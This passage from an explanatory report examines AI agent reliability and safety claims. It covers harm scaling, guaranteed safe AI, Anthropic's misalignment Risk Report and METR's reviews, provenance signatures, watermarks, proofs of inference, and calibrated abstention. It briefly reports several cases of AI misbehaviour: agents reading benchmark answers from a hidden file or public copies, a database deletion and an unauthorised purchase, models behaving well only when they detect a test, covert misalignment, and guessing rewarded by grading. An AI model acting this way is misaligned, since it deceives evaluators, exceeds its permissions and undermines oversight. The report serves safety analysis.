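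The small number of tasks limits what the safety score can show. Even if an agent broke no rule in any of the 26 airline tasks, the zero-failure bound would still allow violations in up to 11% of such tasks. Repeating each task five times helps less than it seems to, because the repeats are not independent. A test of this size can show that an agent is unsafe, but it can't reveal a failure that occurs once in 1,000 actions.

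#### Limits of the study

The study uses two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and includes no models released since mid-2026. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. A language model judged the violations, so its errors affect the results. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study leaves out deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

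The paper also needed corrections after its first release. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so an agent with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file on the computer where they ran, and some went directly to copies on public websites. The published version corrects the formula and blocks access to both the file and the online copies.

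Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed several well-known failures before release, including Replit's database deletion and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. Their claim is plausible but untested, because they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not run them on those systems. A test for destructive actions would reveal the danger only if one of its tasks gave the agent a reason to delete something.

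### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability is worth studying separately from accuracy while agents still make mistakes, even though accuracy is improving quickly. They accept that a perfect agent would not need separate study, since it would be consistent and could state 100% confidence every time and be right. But two agents that are each right 90% of the time can differ in reliability. One may always fail on the same identifiable tenth of tasks, while the other fails on a different tenth each day. An airline could send the first agent's difficult tasks to staff, but it couldn't do this for the second. Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay below 100% on the benchmarks in use, because researchers will keep designing harder ones.

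In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think reliability would stop mattering for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, but say they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising at a constant rate, it would reach 100% within three years. They expect slower progress because going from 99% to 99.9% may be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

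A system that takes a million actions a day will fail 1,000 times a day at 99.9% accuracy and ten times at 99.999%. Those ten failures would not matter much if they were misspelt names, but they would if they were deleted databases.

A more basic problem with the objection is that accuracy measures agreement with whatever standard the test uses. The Mars Polar Lander's landing software would have scored 100% against its requirements. More capability helps only if the agent notices that the requirements are wrong and is allowed to depart from them. An airline may not want to give that permission to an agent that pays refunds.

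### How harm can rise while failures become rarer

Failure rates are usually measured per action, but the amount of harm also depends on how many actions an agent takes and how many of its mistakes are caught. Suppose the airline's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and fails harmfully once in every 1,000. Staff review every action before it takes effect and catch 90% of these failures, so about one a day gets through. The airline then buys a better agent that fails harmfully only once in 10,000 actions. Because it works so well, the airline gives it a million actions a day and ends the review. About 100 harmful failures a day now take effect.

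| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful failures | 1 in 1,000 actions | 1 in 10,000 actions |
| Harmful failures a day | 10 | 100 |
| Share that staff catch | 90% | 0% |
| Harms that get through each day | 1 | 100 |

The new agent is ten times as reliable as the old one, but a hundred times as many harmful actions get through. Dropping the review cancels the improvement, so one action in 10,000 still does harm, and the new agent takes a hundred times as many actions. To keep the total at one harmful action a day without a review, it would have to fail harmfully only once in a million actions, a thousandfold improvement on the old agent.

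Each customer faces the same risk per action as before, so the airline could argue that it is serving a hundred times as many people equally well. That argument is reasonable if the harms are small, separate and easy to put right, but poor if a single failure, such as deleting a shared database, can affect everyone. In that case, the total number of failures per day determines how soon a disaster is likely.

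Keeping the review would reduce harmful failures from 100 a day to ten, but it might not be affordable. If one person can review 200 actions a day, the old agent needs 50 reviewers and the new one needs 5,000. The airline could instead have its 50 reviewers check the riskiest 1% of actions. If half of the harmful failures were among these and the reviewers still caught 90%, they would stop 45 a day and miss the other 55. Reviewers may also catch less than 90%, because people may become less attentive when they see a bad action only once in thousands.

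Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person, who can correct them before anything happens, and agents that act alone. They argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be. The calculation shows that reliability also has to rise with the volume of work. In practice, better performance encourages companies to remove the reviewer and expand the service, which increases the reliability they need.

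The same arithmetic makes incident reports hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, meaning the number of miles, hours or actions in which a failure could have happened. Without that number, readers can't tell whether agents have become less reliable when reported harms rise from one a day to 100, or whether fewer people are getting hurt when a company announces that its failure rate has fallen tenfold.

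### What a safety claim has to contain

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions, and evidence. A safety claim needs these too, but it has to start from the harm instead of the task. Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent's advice will rarely cost anyone a lot of money:

| What the claim must specify | The airline's answer |
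|---|---|
| The harm, and how much of it is acceptable | At most ten customers a year lose more than $500 by relying on the agent's advice |
| The system | The agent, the policy document, the booking record, the staff and the customers |
| The exposure | A million conversations a day |
| How the harm could happen, including when every part works | The agent quotes the policy correctly, but the customer applies it to a different ticket |
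| What prevents or limits the harm | A check of the booking record, a handover to staff and compensation |
| The evidence for each of these measures | Tests, proofs, audits and records of past complaints |
| When the claim lapses | After any change to the model, the policy or the kind of customer |

Ten losses a year in 365 million conversations is one in 36.5 million. To support a claim that losses are this rare by testing alone, the airline would need about 110 million independent conversations without such a loss, and reliable labels for all of them. The airline therefore cannot realistically support the claim unless something other than the agent's accuracy limits the harm.

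The airline could promise to honour any fare advice that its agent gives in writing. The agent would be wrong as often as before, but a customer in Jake Moffatt's position would get his refund without going to a tribunal. This makes the service safer for him without making the agent more reliable. It also gives the airline a good reason to improve the agent, since honouring 300 wrong promises a day at $650 each would cost $195,000.

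This doesn't protect a customer if the agent wrongly tells her that no bereavement fare exists. She pays the full price and has no promise to enforce. If she never finds out, her loss won't appear in the complaints. To find such cases, the airline has to compare a sample of bookings with the fares those customers were eligible for.

Someone also has to decide whether ten losses a year is acceptable. No test can settle this, and the people who bear the losses may choose a different number from the people who save money on staff.

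### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way to make safety claims much stronger. They argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide evidence as strong as that required for aircraft or nuclear plants, and that experiments alone can't supply it. Testers can miss flaws. OpenAI had ChatGPT examined for months before its release, but users got around its restrictions within a day. A developer or intruder can also make a trigger for bad behaviour cryptographically hard to detect.

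Test results also go out of date when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without needing help. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the evidence no longer applies. A very capable system might even detect when it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

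- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters for safety.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would choose the level of risk by collective deliberation.
- A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof that others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

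The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, a limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a historical parallel. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Like guaranteed safe AI, containment verification, described earlier for a small agent framework, has a specification and a verifier. But its proof covers only the software's actions, while guaranteed safe AI aims to cover how those actions affect people. For the airline's refunds, the difference is small because the booking record and payment software make up most of the relevant world. The airline's advice is harder to cover, because the world model would have to describe what a grieving customer does after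 reading it.

#### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal guarantees of safety are unlikely for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the mathematical model it uses matches that world. The most serious threats, such as an engineered virus, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that progress in AI will remove these obstacles soon.

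A simple inequality shows how much depends on the world model:

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm if the model is right + probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall probability of harm can then be as high as 1.0001%. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference. As with any proof, the specification adds a similar doubt because it can differ from what people meant.

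Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection in their proposal. They define the guarantee relative to a world model and allow many models to be used at once, to reflect uncertainty about which is right. They also recommend models that deliberately overstate the range of what could happen. Such a model doesn't have to predict the world precisely. To keep a warehouse cart from hitting anyone, for example, engineers can assume only that people move at no more than 3 metres per second. If the cart needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop, it is safe as long as it brakes whenever someone comes within 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 metres.

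This caution means the cart would hardly ever move in a busy warehouse, where someone is nearly always within 8 metres, like a filter that blocks almost everything. The guarantee also fails if somebody arrives on a bicycle at 6 metres per second. The engineers could reduce that risk by fencing the cart off from people, which simplifies the cart's surroundings instead of adding detail to the model.

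Dickson's doubt about AI's contribution has become less convincing since 2024, at least for software. Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, the kind of work that used to take experts years. But those proofs concern compiled code, which already consists of symbols, and don't establish how a virus spreads or how customers respond to advice. Dickson's objections therefore seem strongest where harm depends on people's bodies or decisions, and weakest where engineers can enclose a system and limit its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, though they can sometimes be defined for particular settings.

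### A safety claim based on limited capability

Developers currently argue for the safety of their most capable models without a guarantee of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is one of the most detailed examples. One section concerns misalignment, which here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, which rest on different kinds of reason:

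- The models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly.
- They are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations, and the expected harm from milder, narrower or already known forms is low.
- Monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that a misaligned model attempted.
- The list of threats is sufficient, and the risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

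The three reasons concern, in order, the models' abilities, their inclinations, and what the surrounding system allows them to do. Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the first two. The models might be better at covert action than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than its researchers think.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident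 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their own review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes. METR (2026) had already raised the doubt about detection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with that report was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

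A model's limited capability can be a sound reason to consider it safe. A model that can't plan an attack won't carry one out, however unreliable its training or monitoring. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. A newer model might be more accurate, more consistent and less likely to break rules in tests, yet still pose a greater risk, because it could do more damage in the rare case where it acted against its developer's intentions.

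METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that this is a practical concern. It covers a different threat, the use of AI to speed up AI development, and draws on much more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As capabilities grow, safety claims will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment, where METR found the evidence less convincing.

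## What signatures, watermarks and proofs of computation certify

A safety claim about the airline's agent no longer applies once someone changes the model, the policy document or the software. Customers and auditors can't see such a change because they receive only text. Signatures, watermarks, hardware attestation and proofs of computation give them evidence of where a reply came from and how a computer produced it. This evidence doesn't establish whether the reply is true, so a wrong answer can pass all of these checks.

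### Digital signatures and content credentials

A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software computes a hash of it, a fixed-length number that almost any change to the file would alter. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can test whether the signature matches.

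RSA, a widely used scheme, does this with remainders. In a small example, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ = 16,384 is divided by 33, which is 16. To check it, a program computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4, the original hash. If somebody edits the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

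The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to images and other files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a record, called a manifest, as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A key certificate signed by an outside authority links the public key to a named company or device. The airline could attach a manifest to a PDF of a customer's fare terms.

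A valid manifest shows that someone with the private key signed its assertions, and that neither the assertions nor the protected parts of the file have changed since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid manifest does not show that the assertions are true. Relying on the manifest also means trusting, among other things, the secrecy of the private key, the authority behind the key certificate, the standard and the checking program.

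In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found faults in much of this trusted base, though not in the underlying cryptography. One photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's key certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. It also lets manufacturers leave part of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unprotected, so the researchers could change a photograph's recorded location without breaking its signature. They could also replace timestamps, because nothing in the signed data refers to them. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their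 remaining concerns.

Computing a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the effort goes into protecting keys and renewing certificates. An image from an Arizona state pilot passed its check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Screenshots and most uploads strip the manifest, so a missing manifest is not evidence of anything.

### Watermarks in text

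A customer who copies the agent's reply into an email loses any manifest, but a watermark stays in the choice of words. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, changes how the decoder picks each token. In a simplified version with one round, the decoder works as follows:

1. Draw two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities.
2. Give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The score depends on a secret key and the preceding tokens, and to anyone without the key it looks like a coin toss.
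3. Keep the candidate with the higher score, or pick at random if they tie.

In unmarked text, about half of the tokens score 1. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. If both draws give the same token, the decoder has no choice to make, and the chance remains one half. The expected share of 1s is therefore

½ + ¼ × (probability that the two draws differ).

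For the refund agent's four candidate tokens, with probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, the draws differ 53% of the time, so the share rises to about 63%. When the model is 99% sure of the next token, the share is only about 50.5%. The full method runs several rounds as a knockout tournament. The detector averages the scores and calculates the probability that unmarked text would reach the same average, as *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) explains.

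The extra draws used for watermarking add little computation to running the model. A detection establishes only that the text has more high-scoring tokens than chance would usually produce, and it relies on the key staying secret, on the detector and on a well-chosen threshold. It doesn't show that the watermarked model wrote the text, because a model trained on watermarked text can inherit the watermark.

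Short texts contain too few tokens for a reliable average. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm. The detector then found 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did barely better than chance, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. This happens because the next token in code is often nearly certain. A reply that quotes the airline's policy word for word has the same problem.

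Editing weakens the watermark further. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed it from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. The detector also returned "uncertain" in 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. The loss depends on the type of editing. In an independent test that the paper cites, the watermark was still detectable in about half of marked texts after one kind of paraphrase and in 23% after translation.

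False alarms matter most when few of the tested texts are watermarked. If 10% are, 81% of flagged texts carry the watermark under the 200-token figures, but only 29% do under the forensic study's detection rate of 20% and false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Neither percentage is high enough to justify accusing someone on the watermark alone.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

An attestation is evidence from a chip about the program it is running. The chip provides a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program even from the people who operate the computer. The client sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents an operator from replaying an old attestation. The chip returns that number and a hash of the software it loaded, and signs both with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client then checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program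 it expected.

Attestation establishes that a particular type of chip had loaded a particular program when the client asked. To tie one reply to that program, the program must also sign the reply with a key that the attestation covers. If the attested hash covers only the software and not the model's parameters, the operator can load a different model without changing the hash.

Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that the client has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaks through signals such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia does not claim that its H100 processor protects against sophisticated physical attacks. The H100 also leaves its main memory and the links between processors unencrypted, while the later B100 encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

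Attestation slows a system little relative to what it provides, if the system is configured well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 with good configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting the lower figure, but they compared runs on the same machine with the protection switched on and off.

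### Proofs that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the chip's manufacturer from the trusted base. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's parameters without listing them. For each reply, it then proves a statement of the form

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the reply, W the committed parameters, x the input and r the seed, a number that determines all the random draws. F is the exact procedure that turns these into text.

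Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model, because a random test can expose an error in a large calculation. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5:

- Multiplying the second matrix by (3, 5) gives (45, 61), and multiplying the first by that gives (167, 379).
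- Multiplying the claimed product by (3, 5) also gives (167, 379), so the claim passes.
- If the last entry had been 51 instead of 50, the result would have been (167, 384), and the claim would have failed.

The test would miss that error only if the second random number were 0, about a one-in-two-billion chance if the checker picks from two billion values. For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes about n² multiplications instead of the usual n³. Modern systems extend this idea to a model's whole calculation. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so nobody has to be present to choose them.

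A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the parameters beyond the truth of the statement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the company's FlashProve system, which has this property. The system in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) does not. About 19,000 of its proofs together would reveal the parameters, so it suits only models whose parameters are already public. The FlashProve costs below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

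| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | By default, the single most probable next token | Every token, the random draws and the point where the reply stops |
| Computing cost compared with an ordinary run | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
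| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |

Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) still called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate is higher partly because it assumes a separate full proof for every token. Solberg reports a 40- to 64-fold gain per parameter and token over zkLLM, the 2024 system the estimate is based on.

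Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the hash functions, the protocol and the checking program. Anthropic used Lean to check proofs about FlashProve's protocol but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. Somebody also has to establish that the committed parameters belong to the model the provider tested and advertised. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published parameters.

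#### The model that the proof covers

Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, because ordinary models compute with rounded decimals, whose sum depends on the order in which they are added. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The effect on answers is smaller, with scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics falling by less than two percentage points for two related models. To honestly prove its replies this way, a provider has to serve the integer version, and earlier test results for the original don't automatically apply to it.

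Song instead proposes to leave the deployed model unchanged and prove randomly chosen parts of its calculation, with an allowance for rounding. If at least half of the work is wrong, each sample has at least an even chance of hitting a wrong part, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts and submitted the most favorable one would still have a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹ of escaping detection.

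The weakness of this design is its threshold, which at the default setting would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. The method should serve its purpose of catching a provider that routes whole conversations to a cheaper model, but it would not reliably catch a small edit, such as deleting the word "not" from "the reduced fare is not available".

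### Checking by running the model again

An auditor who has the parameters, the full input and the seed can run the model again and compare the replies. The second run takes about as much computation as the first. The auditor's computer and copy of the model then make up most of the trusted base.

Even at temperature zero, an honest provider can fail an exact comparison, because the auditor's rerun will probably share its batch with different requests. A different batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding can then change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but if it subtracts the large numbers first, it returns 0.1. Rerunning the same batch on the same server would give the same results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found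 that the number and version of the processors can also change a reply.

The provider can avoid this by using slower routines that always add in the same order, or the auditor can tolerate small differences. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the auditor compares it with values from a rerun. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce the results exactly by simulating how a processor rounds.

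Rerunning is therefore a good option for an auditor or for the airline. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither the parameters nor the hidden part of the prompt, so they would need a proof or an attestation instead.

### A wrong answer that passes every check

Suppose the airline's document search returns an old policy page that allowed claims within 90 days after travel. The agent repeats this rule, the customer flies, and the airline refuses to pay her $380. The airline had signed and watermarked the reply, run the agent on attested hardware, attached a proof that the named model produced the reply, and logged everything. An auditor reruns the model and gets the same text. All of these checks pass because the right model correctly processed the input it was given.

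The proof treats the old page as part of x, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of external tools' outputs from what the method protects. If the page had been current and the model had misread it, the proof would have passed as well, because F is whatever the model computes, including its mistakes. The evidence is still useful once the customer complains:

| Evidence | Established about the wrong reply | Use after the complaint |
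|---|---|---|
| Signature | The airline's key signed this text | The airline can't plausibly deny having sent it |
| Watermark | The text probably contains the model's mark | A lead at most, since the reply is short |
| Attestation | The approved software was running | Rules out an unapproved program |
| Proof of computation | The named model produced this reply from this input | Rules out a swapped model or an altered reply |
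| Log and rerun | The same input and seed give the same reply | Engineers can change one thing at a time |

Engineers can rerun the conversation with the current policy page in place of the old one. If the answer becomes correct, the fault lies in the document search, and retraining the model would waste money. To rerun the conversation, they need the retrieved page, the system prompt and the seed as well as the chat. Many companies may not have them. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log model calls until the customer turns logging on.

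A log also needs protection from its owner. The airline can include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain. It could still rewrite the whole chain undetected unless someone outside the airline holds a recent hash. The customer can also use the signed reply to expose any later version of the log that words it differently.

A signature's value as evidence depends on what is in dispute. Song dismisses a provider's signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That objection holds if the dispute is over whether the airline used the model it advertised, since the airline could sign a false claim. But the signature is strong evidence against the airline in a dispute over what it promised a customer. An attestation or a proof could have shown what kind of program answered Moffatt, but the tribunal didn't need that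 information.

### Whether these marks create false confidence

A customer who sees "verified" beside the 90-day rule may think somebody has checked the rule. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that promotional material for C2PA has sometimes overstated what it does, so the public may trust it too much. They also fear that people may dismiss genuine content because its credentials are missing or have expired. They examined specifications and software, not people's reactions, so their study gives a reason to expect such mistakes but doesn't measure how common they are.

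A valid signature justifies some extra trust. If a fraudster copies the airline's website, the signature helps the customer tell the real agent from the fake one, and the real agent's advice is more likely to be right. But it is a mistake to trust a signed reply more than the airline's record of accuracy justifies. Clear wording could help, such as "Sent by the airline's AI agent. Nobody has checked this advice." *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly recommends letting people inspect and challenge the claims in a signed record instead of reducing them to a badge.

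## Confidence and declining to answer

A notice that nobody has checked the agent's advice looks the same under every reply, so it doesn't help a customer decide which replies to doubt. A stated confidence could help if it tends to be lower when the reply is wrong. The airline could also have the agent decline to answer, or hand the customer to a member of staff, when its confidence is low.

### Calibration and discrimination

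A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of rainy days. A stricter one is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

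Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that assigns confidence at random scores 0.5, and a model that gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

Suppose three agents each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right:

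| Agent | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on 800 questions, 20% on the other 200 | 760 and 40 | Yes | 0.875 |
| C | 60% on the same 800, 50% on the other 200 | 760 and 40 | No | 0.875 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, which is useless to a customer who wants to know whether a particular answer is right. Agent C's percentages are wrong, but they put the answers in the same order as agent B's. With enough labelled answers, the airline could find out that the answers agent C marks "60%" are right 95% of the time, and display that figure instead. No such conversion can help with agent A, because all its answers would still have the same number.

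### Choosing when to answer

An agent can answer selectively if its confidence discriminates, meaning that it tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The airline sets a confidence threshold, and the agent answers only when its confidence meets the threshold. Suppose a policy expert has labelled 1,000 answers from a calibrated agent. The agent was 99% confident in 400 of them, 90% in 300, 70% in 200 and 30% in the last 100.

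| Threshold | Share answered | Wrong answers given | Error among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 440 |
| 90% | 70% | 34 | 4.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 90% | 94 | 10.4% | 30 |
| None | 100% | 164 | 16.4% | 0 |

If we plot the error against the share answered, these four points form a rising curve. No threshold in the table brings the error below 1%, because the last four mistakes come with the highest confidence the agent ever states. If two agents are equally accurate, the one with better discrimination has the lower curve. Agent A's curve would be flat at 20%, because any selection from its answers is no better than a random one.

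A single point on the curve isn't enough to judge an agent, since a vendor can usually lower the error by having it answer fewer questions. At a million conversations a day, a threshold of 90% would send 300,000 customers to the staff. If each employee can handle 200 cases a day, the airline needs 1,500 employees, and they would spend more than half of their time on questions the agent would have answered correctly. The abstentions may also fall mostly on one group of customers. If the agent is unsure about questions on deaths abroad, the customers who ask them will nearly always have to wait.

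The table describes the labelled questions, and the error on new questions may differ. Conformal prediction is one way to choose a cutoff with a guarantee, under the assumptions described earlier.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a scoring rule that ties the threshold to the cost of a mistake. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

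p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75, and 9 points when t = 0.9.

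An airline can use its own costs to calculate when the agent should answer and when it should hand over to staff. Suppose a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 more than a handover. A wrong answer then costs nine times what a right one saves, so the agent should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about bereavement fares costs $650, the ratio is 130 and the threshold rises to 130/131, or about 99.2%.

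Discrimination also raises an agent's score under this rule. At t = 0.75, agent A answers all 1,000 questions and scores 800 − 200 × 3 = 200. Agent B answers only the 800 it is confident about and scores 760 − 40 × 3 = 640. At t = 0.9, agent A has to abstain on every question and scores 0, while agent B still scores 760 − 40 × 9 = 400.

The rule rewards good decisions about whether to answer, not accurate percentages. At t = 0.75, an agent should answer at both 76% and 99% confidence. If customers will see the percentage, the airline needs to score the percentage itself, for example with the Brier score used in the agent tests described earlier.

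### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it and gaining a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that a model that always guesses when unsure would therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty whenever it should.

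The 2026 paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, which counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and the models they release, so the grading favours models that guess.

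They tested the effect on four models from 2025. Each model wrote two answers to every SimpleQA question and then judged whether the two agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The check reduced errors for all four models, but whether it looks like an improvement depends on the scoring:

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score without the check, at −1 per mistake | Score with it |
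|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

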